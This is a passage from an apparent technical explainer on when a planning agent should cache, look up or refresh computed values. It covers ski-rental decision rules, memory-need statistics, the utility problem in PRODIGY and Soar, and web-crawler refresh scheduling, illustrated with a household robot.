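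A low forecast does not require the agent to wait longer before caching. The rule in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) keeps the ordinary break-even point whenever the forecast is below it. If the forecast is right, the uses stop before the agent caches the value, so it does no extra work. If the forecast is wrong, the agent still does less than twice the minimum work. The forecast may also be a probability distribution for N, such as a 60 percent chance of two uses and a 40 percent chance of 50. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) adapts the method to such forecasts and still limits the worst case.

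For values that expire, Zhao and colleagues found that if the agent decides by adding its recent costs to the predicted ones, its worst case has no limit, because a false forecast can trigger a purchase after one tiny trip. Their rule instead requires the recent costs and the predicted costs each to reach the break-even point. With β at 0.18, the total cost is then at most about 1.7 times the best possible if the forecasts are right, and 5.6 times if they are arbitrarily wrong.

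### Predicting need from past use

An agent that has kept a record of past uses can make its own forecast. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, measured how well past use predicts future use in three sets of data:

- words in *New York Times* headlines over 730 days
- words that adults said to children
- the senders of nearly five years of Anderson's email.

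They treated each appearance of a word or sender as a demand on someone's memory. They counted how often an item had come up in the last 100 days or utterances, and checked whether it came up on the next day or in the next utterance.

The chance of needing an item was proportional to how often it had come up before, with a ratio of 1 for headlines, 0.9 for email and 0.76 for speech to children. So if the robot had used a ladder on 20 of its last 100 errands, these ratios would suggest a 15 to 20 percent chance that it will need one on the next. According to Anderson and Schooler, ratios fall below 1 because new items keep appearing. An agent has no record for new items, so it needs another way to decide about them, such as the ski rental rule.

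Recency mattered too. Anderson and Schooler measured it with odds, the chance that an item comes up divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds fell as a power of the time t since the last use:

**need odds ∝ t<sup>−d</sup>**

The exponent d was 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. With an exponent of 0.73, doubling the time since the last use lowers the odds of another use by about 40 percent. The decline slows as time passes. Between one week and eight weeks after the last use, the odds fall to 22 percent of their earlier level, whereas halving every week would reduce them to less than 1 percent. An agent that assumed steady halving would discard the values of old subgoals too soon.

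The spacing of past uses also helps predict the next one. Among items that had come up exactly twice, those with closely spaced uses were more likely to come up again if the last use was recent, while those with widely spaced uses were more likely to return if it was long ago. Anderson and Schooler explain this with a model in which items differ in how much demand there is for them and how quickly that demand rises and falls. Two uses close together, followed by a long gap, suggest a burst of demand that has ended. If the robot needed a ladder twice during one weekend of painting last spring, it may not need one again for a long time.

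The agent can also use its current situation to estimate whether it will need a subgoal again. *Recency and Context* bases the odds of needing a memory partly on how similar the present context is to earlier contexts in which the memory was useful. A count of past uses alone would give the same low probability of needing an umbrella every day, but that probability should rise when the sky looks rainy.

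These results come from data on words and email senders, and subgoals may recur in a different pattern. They also predict only the next day or utterance, whereas N counts all later uses. Multiplying a 20 percent chance by 100 errands gives an N of 20 only if demand stays the same, and the spacing results suggest that it often doesn't. Such an estimate is safer as a forecast in a rule like Kumar and colleagues' than as a reason to build at once.

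### Why a few subgoals may account for most uses

Need is often very uneven. Anderson and Schooler expect most memories to have almost no chance of being useful at a given moment, and a few to have a high chance. They compare this pattern to word frequencies and firm sizes. In one common form, the need for an item is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most needed item comes up half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often.

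If 1,000 subgoals follow this pattern, the top ten account for about 39 percent of all uses:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) = 2.93 / 7.49 = 0.39

The top 100 subgoals account for 69 percent, and the bottom 500 for 9 percent. Subgoals that many tasks share tend to rank near the top, because each one's probability is a sum over those tasks.

The more uses there are in total, the further down the ranking an agent should cache. Suppose the robot will need subgoal values 1,000 times in all, and every subgoal has the same figures as charge, so a stored value gains 8.2 points per use and takes 30 points to build. The top subgoal then comes up about 134 times, and the subgoal at rank 36 about 3.7 times, which is just enough to break even. Storing those 36 values covers 56 percent of the uses and gains about 3,490 points. Storing the values of all 1,000 subgoals would lose 21,800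 points, because most of them would be used too rarely to recover the 30 points. With 10,000 uses, the robot should store about 365 values.

The robot could pick out those 36 subgoals in advance only if it knew the ranking. With the ski rental rule, it would plan from scratch for the first three uses of each subgoal and build the stored value at the fourth. It would store 33 values and gain about 2,680 points, or 77 percent of what it could have gained if it had known every N from the start.

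## How much computation does each reuse save?

So far, every reuse has saved the household robot 10 points of planning, whatever the subgoal. In practice, the saving depends on how much search the stored value replaces, which can be thousands of possible paths or just two or three. The agent also has to find the right entry in its store, and AI researchers in the 1980s discovered that the lookup could take longer than the planning it replaced.

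### Counting the paths

Suppose the robot has b options at each step and an errand takes d steps. A full search follows every sequence of options to its end and reaches b<sup>d</sup> endpoints. If the robot stops searching after k steps and reads a stored value for each situation it could be in by then, it reaches only b<sup>k</sup>. With three options per step and eight steps, a full search reaches 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, endpoints, while a search that stops after four steps reaches 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81. If the full search takes 10 points of effort, the shorter one takes about 0.12, so S is nearly 9.9.

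However, the robot now has to do 81 lookups instead of one. Let ℓ be the number of endpoints it could examine in the time that one lookup takes. The shorter search then takes as long as examining b<sup>k</sup> × (1 + ℓ) endpoints, so it saves effort only if

**b<sup>d − k</sup> > 1 + ℓ**

When the robot stops after four steps, the left side is 81, so the search saves effort provided a lookup takes less time than examining 80 endpoints. If a lookup takes as long as examining ten endpoints, the right side is 11, and the robot must cut at least three steps from the search, because cutting two would make the left side only 9.

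If lookups take almost no time, most of the saving comes from cutting the last few steps. Stopping one step early removes two thirds of the endpoints, and stopping two steps early removes eight ninths. Reducing the depth from four to one removes only another 78 and leaves the robot relying on stored values for nearly everything. The robot has good reason to search the first few steps, since this takes little computation and may reveal a laundry basket in the corridor.

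Some of the computation saved may only be postponed. A robot that plans as far as its dock still has to plan the rest of the errand once it has charged. If that takes another four steps, it examines 81 more endpoints, or 162 in all. This is still about a fortieth of the full search, because the number of endpoints multiplies with each step planned in a single search.

An agent can also save work by planning less often. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* describes a task in which looking d steps ahead means comparing 2<sup>d</sup> paths, each requiring d additions. Looking eight steps ahead takes 2,048 additions, compared with 64 for four steps. A person who recalculates only every second step halves the work per step. The strategies inferred from people's choices showed a trade-off between looking further ahead and recalculating more often, as one would expect if people had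 a limited number of computations for each step.

### When there is little to save

On a shallow problem, a stored value replaces very little search. With three options at each of two steps, a full search has nine endpoints, and stopping after the first step saves six of them. The empty tray from earlier is an example.

Good rules of thumb also reduce the saving. If they let the robot quickly dismiss enough options to leave an average of 1.5 per step, a full search of eight steps has about 26 endpoints and a search of four steps has about five. The stored values then save about 21 endpoints instead of 6,480.

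The formula b<sup>d</sup> also overestimates the work when many paths lead to the same place. *Breadth-first search* examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on, and never examines a place twice. In a house with 12 rooms, it examines at most 12 rooms to find a path to any of them. Wentworth's number game needs only a small table for the same reason.

Stored values may save very few points even when they remove 99 percent of a search. If the whole search takes half a point of effort and a lookup takes one point, the robot should plan from scratch every time.

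### Choosing subgoals that make planning cheaper

Some subgoals shorten a search much more than others. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of which ones an agent should choose. In its example, someone leaving work needs to find the post office. They could plan the whole route, or first go to a familiar café from which the rest is easier to work out.

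The model begins with the value of planning a route from a state s to a subgoal z:

R<sub>Alg</sub>(s, z) = Σ<sub>π, t</sub> P<sub>Alg</sub>(π, t | s, z) × [R(π) − t]

Here π is a route, t is the time the planner takes to find it, and P<sub>Alg</sub> is the probability that a given planning algorithm finds that route in that time. R(π) is the negative of the route's length, so the value is the negative of the expected sum of route length and planning time, where one unit of planning time counts as much as one step.

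The agent then chains subgoals together until it reaches its goal g. From each state, it picks the next subgoal that gives the highest total:

V(s) = max<sub>z</sub> [R<sub>Alg</sub>(s, z) + V(z)], with V(g) = 0

The goal is always one of the options, so the agent can also plan straight to it. Suppose the direct route from the kitchen to the gate is six steps long and takes 90 units of planning, for a value of −96. Suppose also that the porch is halfway along this route, and that each three-step half takes 12 units to plan. Going by way of the porch then has a value of −15 − 15 = −30. If the porch is instead slightly out of the way, so that each half is four steps long and takes 14 units to plan, the value is −36. This is still better than −96, so the robot should plan by way of the porch even though it walks two extra steps.

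The same subgoals have to serve every task in the environment, so the value of a set of subgoals is its average value over all pairs of start and goal, weighted by how likely each pair is. The model doesn't include the effort of finding the best set, which would add to the build cost, B. Correa and colleagues note that finding it by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. The agent in the model plans each task without reusing earlier routes, so subgoals can reduce planning even when it stores no solutions.

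### The saving depends on the planner

The same subgoal can greatly reduce planning with one algorithm and increase it with another. To find a goal eight steps away on a large open grid, breadth-first search may have to examine all 145 squares within eight steps of the start. A subgoal at the midpoint splits this into two searches of up to 41 squares each, or 82 in all. That saves 43 percent, compared with about 98 percent for the tree of 6,561 endpoints.

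*Iterative deepening* tries every path of one step, then starts again and tries every path of up to two steps, and so on. It needs little memory because it stores only the current path, but it visits the same places many times. The number of paths grows exponentially with the distance, so a midpoint can save far more work here than in breadth-first search.

Correa and colleagues show that adding a subgoal never shortens a random walk on average, where a random walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbour until it reaches the goal. The expected number of moves to the subgoal plus the expected number from there to the goal is at least the expected number without the subgoal, and the two are equal only if every path to the goal passes through the subgoal. For example, if four rooms form a ring, a robot wandering at random takes an average of four moves to reach the opposite room. Requiring it to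 visit one particular room in between raises the average to six, because without that requirement the robot often reaches the goal through the other room.

### Do people choose subgoals that save planning?

To test the model, Correa and colleagues had each participant learn and navigate one of 30 networks, each with eight locations. The screen showed the locations as icons placed randomly around a circle, so the distance between two icons did not indicate how many moves apart they were. During a trial, participants could see only the connections from their current location.

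Each participant did 30 trials that required at least two moves, alternating with 30 filler trials that required only one. The experimenters chose the filler trials to even out how often participants visited each location. Without the filler trials, the most useful subgoals would also have been the most visited locations, and participants might have named them just because they were familiar.

Participants then chose a location they would visit along the way on each of ten journeys. Later, for the same journeys, they chose the location they would set as a subgoal. At the end, they picked one place they would like to be able to teleport to. Of the 952 people who finished, the analysis included the 806 who had navigated efficiently enough.

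The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, so higher is better, but they are comparable only within a column.

| What the theory uses to predict the subgoal | Subgoal | Place along the way | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a location lies on shortest routes | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost with iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
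| Planning cost with breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Shortest description of the best routes | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Regions inferred from the connections | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the participant had visited a location | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Planning cost with a random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

The amount of computation needed for planning predicted people's subgoals well, but only with a suitable search algorithm. A simpler measure, *betweenness centrality*, predicted them best. It is the proportion of shortest routes between all pairs of locations that pass through a given one. This is close to a measure of recurrence, since many tasks share a location that lies on many shortest routes. Across all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations, betweenness centrality also agreed closely with the amount of computation needed for planning under iterative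 deepening. People may therefore be using it as a shortcut, although calculating it exactly would require finding the shortest routes between every pair of locations.

The experiment gives much weaker evidence about how much effort the subgoals saved. Participants who chose subgoals more often tended to take shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29 with route length), but they didn't finish trials any faster (a correlation of 0.01 with time). Correa and colleagues didn't design the experiment to measure response times, and they couldn't observe which search algorithm people used. Participants also read on the screen that setting subgoals might help, so the results don't measure how often people would have set them unprompted.

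Choosing such subgoals may not require calculating how much computation planning takes. *Learning to Decompose* reports that human-like preferences also emerged in neural networks that learned to navigate networks of this kind.

### The utility problem

Researchers working on *explanation-based learning* found out how much work lookups can take. In this method, a program solves a problem, works out why a choice succeeded or failed, and turns the explanation into a general rule. For example, a robot that picks up a tray and then finds the door closed might learn to open doors before picking up trays. Such a rule stores a choice rather than a value, but like a cached value, it saves planning and takes time to look up.

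Steven Minton found that one of these programs, called Morris, got slower as it learned more rules. According to Holder (1990), the time it took to check whether the rules applied could outweigh the benefit of applying them. Minton named this the *utility problem*, and he designed a planning system called PRODIGY to solve it. For each rule, PRODIGY kept estimates of three quantities and combined them:

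**utility of a rule = average saving × application frequency − average match cost**

The *match cost* is the work of checking whether the rule's conditions hold. PRODIGY did this work whenever it considered the rule, even if the rule did not apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that the total benefit of applying the knowledge must outweigh the total work of testing whether it applies.

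The payoff formula used so far counts the computation for a lookup, m, only on the N occasions when the agent uses the value. Suppose the robot needs the umbrella on 3 of its 100 errands, but has to check on every errand whether the umbrella's stored value applies. If using the value saves 10 points of planning and each check takes 1 point, storing it has a utility of 10 × 0.03 − 1 = −0.7 points per errand. Storing the value helps only if each check takes less than 0.3 points.

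### How well PRODIGY worked

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs on machines. In each domain, the system learned rules from training problems, evaluated them, and then solved increasingly complex test problems. According to *Book Review*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book on the project, the learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster, which was close to the improvement from handwritten rules. PRODIGY usually kept only about 20 percent of the rules it generated, and it needed both to discard the rest and to simplify the ones it kept.

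Zito-Wolf points out that the speed-up should have been larger on harder problems. If rules reduce the options at each step from three to two, a four-step search shrinks from 81 endpoints to 16, a factor of about 5, and an eight-step search shrinks from 6,561 to 256, a factor of about 26. PRODIGY was consistently faster with its rules, but the results did not clearly show this exponential pattern. Zito-Wolf could not tell whether the cause was the testing method, the way Minton presented the data, or PRODIGY itself.

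PRODIGY's estimates of savings could also be wrong. Gratch and DeJong (1992) explain in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY directly measured the computation spent matching a rule, but used a single example to estimate how much the rule saved, then counted that amount every time the rule applied. It dropped a rule when the total computation spent matching it exceeded the total estimated saving, so a harmful rule could survive if the example was unusual.

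PRODIGY also estimated the value of each rule as if it were the only one. Suppose two rules both stop the robot from considering the same blocked route, which saves 10 points of planning, and each takes 6 points to check. Either rule alone gains 4 points. Together they save only 10 points but take 12 to check, so the robot loses 2 points while PRODIGY calculates a gain of 8. According to Gratch and DeJong, these two simplifications could lead PRODIGY to learn rules that made it up to ten times slower than it was without any.

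Gratch and DeJong's own system, COMPOSER, evaluates candidate rules before using them. While solving a training problem, it records which paths each rule would have avoided and how long the rule takes to check. It adds a rule only when there is strong statistical evidence that the rule helps, and then discards its data on the others, because the new rule may change how much they save. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in all three domains where it was compared with other methods, including one in which it adopted no rules.

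This caution slows learning, because COMPOSER has to check candidate rules before it can benefit from them. PALO, a rival method with stricter statistical guarantees, adopted no rules in the 100 training problems given to the other systems.

Another way to select rules is by the explanations behind them. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* argues that PRODIGY relied on nonrecursive explanations. A recursive explanation uses one instance of a claim to prove another, such as proving that the robot can clear one box because it can clear the box on top of it. Gratch and DeJong tested a version of PRODIGY that kept only rules from nonrecursive explanations, and their results cast doubt on whether such rules are reliably useful.

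### The cost of many rules

Even if every rule is quick to check, thousands of them may not be. Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when the checking uses up the whole saving. Suppose a planner visits C states without rules and C′ with them. At each state it spends R<sub>o</sub> on retrieving the possible actions and R<sub>c</sub> on checking its rules. The rules slow it down if

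**C′ × R<sub>c</sub> > (C − C′) × R<sub>o</sub>**

If the rules reduce the search from 6,561 states to 81, the planner loses time once checking them at each state takes more than 80 times as long as retrieving the actions. If it checks rules one after another, and each takes a tenth as long as retrieving the actions, the limit is 800 rules. Better rules would raise the limit, but only to about 8,190 even if they led the planner straight to a goal eight steps away.

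A planner can use a much larger store if it consults the store only once per problem. Francis and Ram's example is *case-based reasoning*, in which a system retrieves the solution to a similar past problem and adapts it. If adapting the solution takes 81 steps, each as much work as one of the planner's, the single retrieval can take up to 6,480 steps before it cancels the saving. In that time the system could search through 64,800 stored cases. Similarly, the robot's lookups can be slower if it needs one stored value per errand instead of one at each of 81 endpoints.

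Better indexing also helps. Doorenbos used the term *average growth effect* for the combined computation that many rules require, and showed that a system could learn over a million rules while the computation needed to run it grew more slowly than the number of rules. Kim and Rosenbloom's *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes his method as checking a condition only once when several rules share it, and avoiding work on irrelevant rules. The robot could do something similar by grouping its stored values by room.

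Without such a method, it may be best to stop learning early. In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry had a program keep every rule it learned and measured how much matching it did on a separate set of problems. When they trained it to parse sentences, matching was lowest after four training problems and then rose steadily. In an artificial domain, it was lowest after three. The early problems supplied the rules for common situations, and later ones added rules that the program rarely needed but still had to check.

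The amount of matching also depended on how varied the tasks were. When the program only had to build towers two blocks high, it learned all the rules it needed from the first problem, and further training added none. When some towers were three or four blocks high, the rules for taller towers interfered with those for shorter ones, and matching increased again.

### When a single rule takes too long

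Checking one learned rule can take longer than solving the original problem because the check can itself require a search. Kim and Rosenbloom studied this in Soar, an AI system that solves problems by applying rules. In one task, Soar has to find out whether it can get from one point on a grid to another. Suppose it finds a three-step path and learns the rule that a point is reachable if three connected steps lead to it. Each point has four neighbours, so there are 64 possible three-step paths. Soar originally found its path quickly because it had other rules for choosing which direction to try first. The learned rule leaves out that guidance so that it applies more widely, and Soar may then have to try many of the 64 paths to check it.

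Tambe and colleagues had already found that allowing only simple kinds of rules kept the computation needed to check a rule from growing faster than the rule's length. But a system may need many more of these simple rules for the same task, and each may apply to very few problems.

Kim and Rosenbloom changed how the system learns instead. Their method keeps the guidance about which options to try first as part of the rule. It merges equivalent partial matches, so the system processes them only once. It also preserves the structure of the original reasoning, in which the system completed separate parts before combining them. Ordinary learning flattens these parts into one long list of conditions. Kim and Rosenbloom proved that using a rule learned this way never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. In the payoff formula, this means m can't exceed S.

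Kim and Rosenbloom had earlier tested the change in structure on 12 grid problems. The system averaged 0.46 seconds without learning, 1.42 seconds with flattened rules and 0.34 seconds with structured ones. A flattened rule produced up to 2,916 partial matches at a single condition, compared with at most four for its structured version. They also tested a puzzle in which the system places numbered tiles in a square so that the lines have equal sums. Structured rules cut the average time from 4.51 seconds to 0.50. With flattened rules, the system ran out of memory on the first part of the puzzle, after more than eight million partial matches.

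Kim and Rosenbloom argue that a system acting in real time needs a guarantee that no use of a rule will take longer than planning afresh. They consider this more important than a good average speed, because one very slow rule could delay the system at a crucial moment. The guarantee makes the rules somewhat more specific, since each one now includes some of the guidance from the original problem, and this reduces N, the number of later uses.

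## What does a stale value cost, and when should it be recomputed?

So far, the household robot's risk of using a stale value has been a fixed number, q. In practice, the risk usually grows the longer it has been since the robot last calculated the value. The robot can keep q low by recalculating often, but each recalculation takes points away from errands. How often it should recalculate depends on how quickly values go out of date, how many points it loses by using a stale one, and whether it has an easier way to find out that something has changed.

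### Four ways for a stored value to be wrong

The most obvious cause of a stale value is a change in the world, such as a new wall socket by the workbench that makes trips to the dock worth less. The robot may not find out for weeks, because the stored number stays the same.

A change of goal can also make stored values stale. Suppose the family used to want as many errands done as possible and now wants quiet in the house before noon. A morning trip to the dock loses most of its value, although the dock and the battery haven't changed. Psychologists produce this kind of staleness on purpose when they feed a rat until it no longer wants the food it has learned to work for. A single instruction can make hundreds of stored values wrong, and an agent often knows that its goal has changed but not which values depended on the old one.

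The agent's own abilities also change. A new battery that lasts all day makes charging before an errand less valuable, and a worn one makes it more valuable. Wear is hard to notice because it happens gradually.

Finally, a value may never have suited the current task. The robot's average value for charge is too high for a trip across the kitchen and too low for a long one to the gate. Recalculating the average won't help, since the robot will get the same number again. It can reduce this loss only by storing separate values for different errands or by planning the unusual ones from scratch.

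### Errors that change no choice

A wrong stored value does harm only if it leads the agent to make a different choice than the true value would, so correcting it otherwise gains nothing. Suppose the robot's stored value for charging is 3.5 points and the delay loses 2, so the robot charges. If the new socket reduces the true value to 2.5, the stored value is wrong by a full point, but the robot is still right to charge. If the true value falls to 0.5, the robot loses 2 points to the delay and gains only 0.5, a net loss of 1.5 on each trip.

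Shahaf and Horvitz judge computation by the same standard. Their *expected value of computation* is the expected improvement in the agent's behaviour from refining a result, minus the value of the time this takes. Refining a number without changing the agent's behaviour therefore has negative value, because it takes time.

If c, the chance per day that a value changes, counts harmless changes, then L, the average loss per use from a stale value, must include them too. Suppose the value of charge changes once in 25 days on average, and only one change in four affects what the robot does, losing it 100 points per use. Counting every change gives c = 0.04 and L = 25. Counting only the harmful changes gives c = 0.01 and L = 100. Both give cL = 1, and the best time to refresh depends on c and L only through this product.

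### How often to refresh

The refresh rule below is a new derivation from the payoff formula, not a published result. Suppose the robot uses a value r times a day and recalculates it every T days, at B points each time. If cT is small, the chance that the value is stale t days after a refresh is about ct, which averages cT/2 over the whole interval. The robot then loses an average of r × (cT/2) × L points a day to stale values, so

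**cost per day = B/T + rcLT/2**

The lookups add another rm points a day, whatever T is. Frequent refreshing makes the first term large and infrequent refreshing makes the second term large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

**best T = √(2B / (rcL))**

**cost per use = √(2BcL / r)**

Caching beats fresh planning if this cost per use plus the lookup cost m is less than S, or

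**r > 2BcL / (S − m)²**

Suppose the robot uses the value of charge once a day. Planning afresh and refreshing the cached value each take 10 points, lookups take none, and using a stale value loses 100 points because it strands the robot until someone comes home. If c is 0.01, the best refresh interval is √20, or about 4.5 days. The robot then loses about 4.5 points a day, half to refreshing and half to stale values, compared with 10 if it planned afresh each day.

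The robot must use the value at least 0.2 times per day, or once every five days, for caching to break even. At that rate, the best refresh interval is ten days, which covers two uses. Over each interval, the robot spends 10 points on the refresh and expects to lose 10 to stale values, which together equal the points needed for two fresh plans. If the value never went stale, a single use would save enough points to make up for building it.

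The minimum number of uses per day is inversely proportional to the square of the saving, so it rises quickly as the saving shrinks. If fresh planning took 5 points instead of 10, the minimum would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The saving also shrinks when the cached value doesn't suit the task. If it doesn't suit 2 percent of errands, the robot loses another 2 points per use however often it refreshes the value, and the minimum rises from 0.2 to about 0.31.

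Mistakes about c matter less. If the robot believes changes are four times as frequent as they are, it refreshes twice as often as it should, and its daily cost rises 25 percent, from 4.5 to 5.6 points. The cost rises by the same amount if the robot believes changes are a quarter as frequent as they are.

Ling and Mi (2004), in *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost*, derived a similar square-root formula for refreshing copies of web pages. In their model, each missed update adds a penalty that grows with the time since the update, whether or not anyone requests the page. The best interval therefore doesn't depend on the number of requests. They didn't compare refreshing a copy with keeping none. They also proved that refreshing at random intervals can't beat the best fixed interval.

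### When the refresh rule doesn't hold

The chance that the value is stale can't exceed 1, so it can't keep rising in a straight line. Its exact average over an interval is 1 − (1 − e<sup>−cT</sup>)/(cT). Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* gives a formula for copied data from which this follows. With a 4.5-day interval, the exact figure and the straight-line approximation are both about 2.2 percent. If the robot waited 100 days, long enough for one change on average, the value would be stale 37 percent of the time, while the approximation would give 50 percent.

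This limit matters most when L is less than S − m, because even a permanently stale value is then better than planning from scratch. For instance, if a stale value loses only 6 points and planning takes 10, the robot gains at least 4 points on every use. It recovers the 10 points spent building the value by the third use, even if the value was wrong from the start, so there is no minimum rate of use. A refreshed value stays correct for 100 days on average, so refreshing a stale one is still worthwhile if the robot expects to use it at least twice in that time. If the robot needs the value less than once every 60 days, it should build the value once and never refresh it.

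The rule also assumes that the agent is equally likely to need a value whether or not that value has changed. If the robot looks up the umbrella's value mainly when the weather changes, it will find more stale values than the rule predicts.

An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better without scheduled refreshing. Suppose the robot realizes, after being stranded once, that its value for charge is wrong. Each change leads to one loss of 100 points and one recalculation, which together average 1.1 points a day if a change happens every 100 days. The scheduled rule suits losses that the agent can't trace to their cause, such as those from slightly inefficient trips.

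Nor does the robot have to refresh on a fixed schedule. Abolhassani, Tadrous and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Push and Pull-Based Edge Caching For Dynamic Content*, studied a network in which a local store serves users and a distant database holds the current version of each item. Fetching an item has a fixed cost, and serving an old copy has a penalty for every version it is behind. The local store sees each request but not the changes. Its best policy is to wait a certain time after each fetch and then fetch again at the next request. In the robot's terms, and again for small cT, the waiting time is

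**wait = [√(1 + 2rB/(cL)) − 1] / r**

For the value of charge this is 3.6 days, and the robot loses 3.6 points a day instead of 4.5, because it always uses a refreshed value at least once while the value is certain to be correct. Caching also no longer needs a minimum of 0.2 uses a day to be worthwhile. When refreshing takes no more effort than planning afresh, the robot can refresh at every use and do no worse than if it planned afresh each time. If refreshing took 30 points, the minimum would be 0.4 uses a day, compared with 0.6 on a fixed schedule.

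The database can track changes to an item but not individual requests for it. Its best policy is to send a new copy once the old one is a certain number of versions behind. According to Abolhassani and colleagues, leaving the refresh decision to the local store gives a lower total penalty for items with fewer requests than changes, and leaving it to the database does so for items with more than twice as many requests as changes. This assumes that a fetch carries a larger penalty than serving a copy one version old.

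The robot uses the value of charge about 100 times for every change, so it would gain a lot if the family always told it about changes. It could then recalculate only after a change, which would use 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points a day. Nearly all of the 4.5 points a day therefore comes from not knowing when the value has changed. On the 4.5-day schedule, about 96 percent of refreshes produce the number the robot already had.

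### Checking before use

Often the robot can check whether a value still holds without recalculating it, as when it glanced at the yard to see whether the car was in the way. Suppose a check takes k points and never makes a mistake, and the robot plans afresh whenever the check shows that the value is stale. Without the check it loses qL on average. With the check it spends k + qS. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

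**q(L − S) > k**

With L at 100, S at 10 and k at 1, checking the stored value is better than using it unchecked only if q is above 1/90, or about 1.1 percent. If q is above 90 percent, the check will almost always send the robot back to planning, so the robot should plan from the start and skip both the check and the stored value. If no check were available, the stored value would be worth using only if q were below 10 percent.

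A check can't help with the current use if L is less than S, because correcting the mistake would lose more points than the mistake itself. The check could still help later uses if the robot stores the result. The rule leaves out that benefit, so it slightly underestimates how often checking is worthwhile.

With one change per 100 days, q reaches 1.1 percent about a day after the last refresh or successful check. A robot that checks at every daily use uses 1 point on the check and has a 1 percent chance of needing another 10 for a new plan. That averages 1.1 points a day, about a quarter of what refreshing on schedule uses.

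The check should look for changes that would alter the choice. Suppose a value is stale on 4 percent of uses, but only a quarter of those stale values lead to a wrong choice, and each wrong choice loses 40 points. L is then 10, the same as S, so a check that detects every change gains nothing, because it sends the robot back to planning four times for each mistake it prevents. A check that detects only the harmful changes would gain 0.01 × (40 − 10) = 0.3 points per use, before subtracting k. For example, the robot might check whether it can still reach the dock, but not whether someone has moved the rug in front of it.

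Most checks are imperfect. If a check detects a fraction h of stale values and wrongly rejects a fraction f of good ones, it is worthwhile only if

**qh(L − S) > k + (1 − q)fS**

If the robot's check misses half of the stale values and rejects 5 percent of the good ones, the minimum q rises from 1.1 to 3.3 percent.

### What search engines refresh

A search engine keeps copies of web pages, and a program called a *crawler* revisits the pages to update the copies. Like the robot's stored values, the copies go out of date without notice. But a crawler has a fixed number of visits to divide among its pages, so visiting one page more often means visiting another less often.

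Shahaf and Horvitz describe a version with a *proxy server*, a computer that passes web pages on to users and keeps copies. At each step, page i changes with probability c<sub>i</sub> and receives an average of r<sub>i</sub> requests. The server earns a reward for each request it answers with an up-to-date copy. They point out that the best policy repeats in a cycle. In a related setting, a stored result loses value while it waits, so the work is best finished shortly before the result is needed.

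Cho and Garcia-Molina found that it can be a mistake to visit pages more often because they change more often. In their example, two pages are equally important. One changes at some point every day, and the other changes nine times a day, once in each ninth of the day. The crawler can make only one visit a day. If it visits the slower page at midday, there is a one in two chance that the page has already changed, in which case the new copy stays correct for the remaining half day. The expected gain is a quarter of a day. If it visits the faster page halfway through one of the nine intervals, the chance of catching that interval's change is also one in two, but the new copy stays correct for only another eighteenth of a day. The expected gain is 1/36 of a day, a ninth as much.

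They also worked out the best way to divide five visits a day among five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day. The pages should get 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits respectively, so the crawler should never visit the page that changes most. They proved that visiting every page at the same rate is always better than visiting pages in proportion to how often they change.

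Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, solved the problem for pages that differ in both popularity and rate of change. Shahaf was one of the authors. If page i receives μ<sub>i</sub> requests and changes Δ<sub>i</sub> times per unit of time, a crawler that visits at random moments should visit it at the rate

**ρ<sub>i</sub> = √(μ<sub>i</sub>Δ<sub>i</sub> / λ) − Δ<sub>i</sub>**

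or never, if μ<sub>i</sub>/Δ<sub>i</sub> is at or below λ. Here λ acts as the price of a visit, and the crawler sets it so that the visits add up to the number it can make. In numerical experiments, a regular schedule based on these rates achieved 99 percent of the best possible result.

The ratio μ/Δ is the average number of requests that arrive before the page changes again, which is the most that a single visit can achieve, so more requests always make a visit more valuable. More frequent changes make it more likely that the copy needs replacing, but they also shorten the life of the new copy. At first the need for replacement has the stronger effect, and the best visit rate rises with the rate of change. The best visit rate peaks when the rate of change is a quarter of the level at which the crawler gives up on the page, and then falls to zero.

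By the same reasoning, refreshing one of the robot's stale values prevents a loss of L on each of about r/c uses, so it is wasteful if r/c is less than B/L. The value of charge would have to change more than ten times a day for refreshing to be wasteful. But the robot can also plan from scratch, which is better than refreshing on a schedule if the value changes more than once in 20 days. For the open back door, glancing at the yard is better than either method.

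### Should a very stale value count as worse?

In the model of Azar and colleagues, a copy is either fresh or stale, and missing ten changes is no worse than missing one. Kolobov, Peres and colleagues, in *Staying up to Date with Online Content Changes Using Reinforcement Learning*, object that this leaves many pages out of date forever. They use a penalty that grows with each missed change. The first adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The total has no upper limit, so the crawler eventually visits every page that changes. Its best visit rate becomes

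**ρ<sub>i</sub> = [√(Δ<sub>i</sub>² + 4μ<sub>i</sub>Δ<sub>i</sub>/λ) − Δ<sub>i</sub>] / 2**

The table compares the two formulas for a page with nine requests a day, with λ set to 1 in both.

| Changes per day | Visits per day, one penalty for any staleness | Visits per day, penalty for each missed change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 6.4 |

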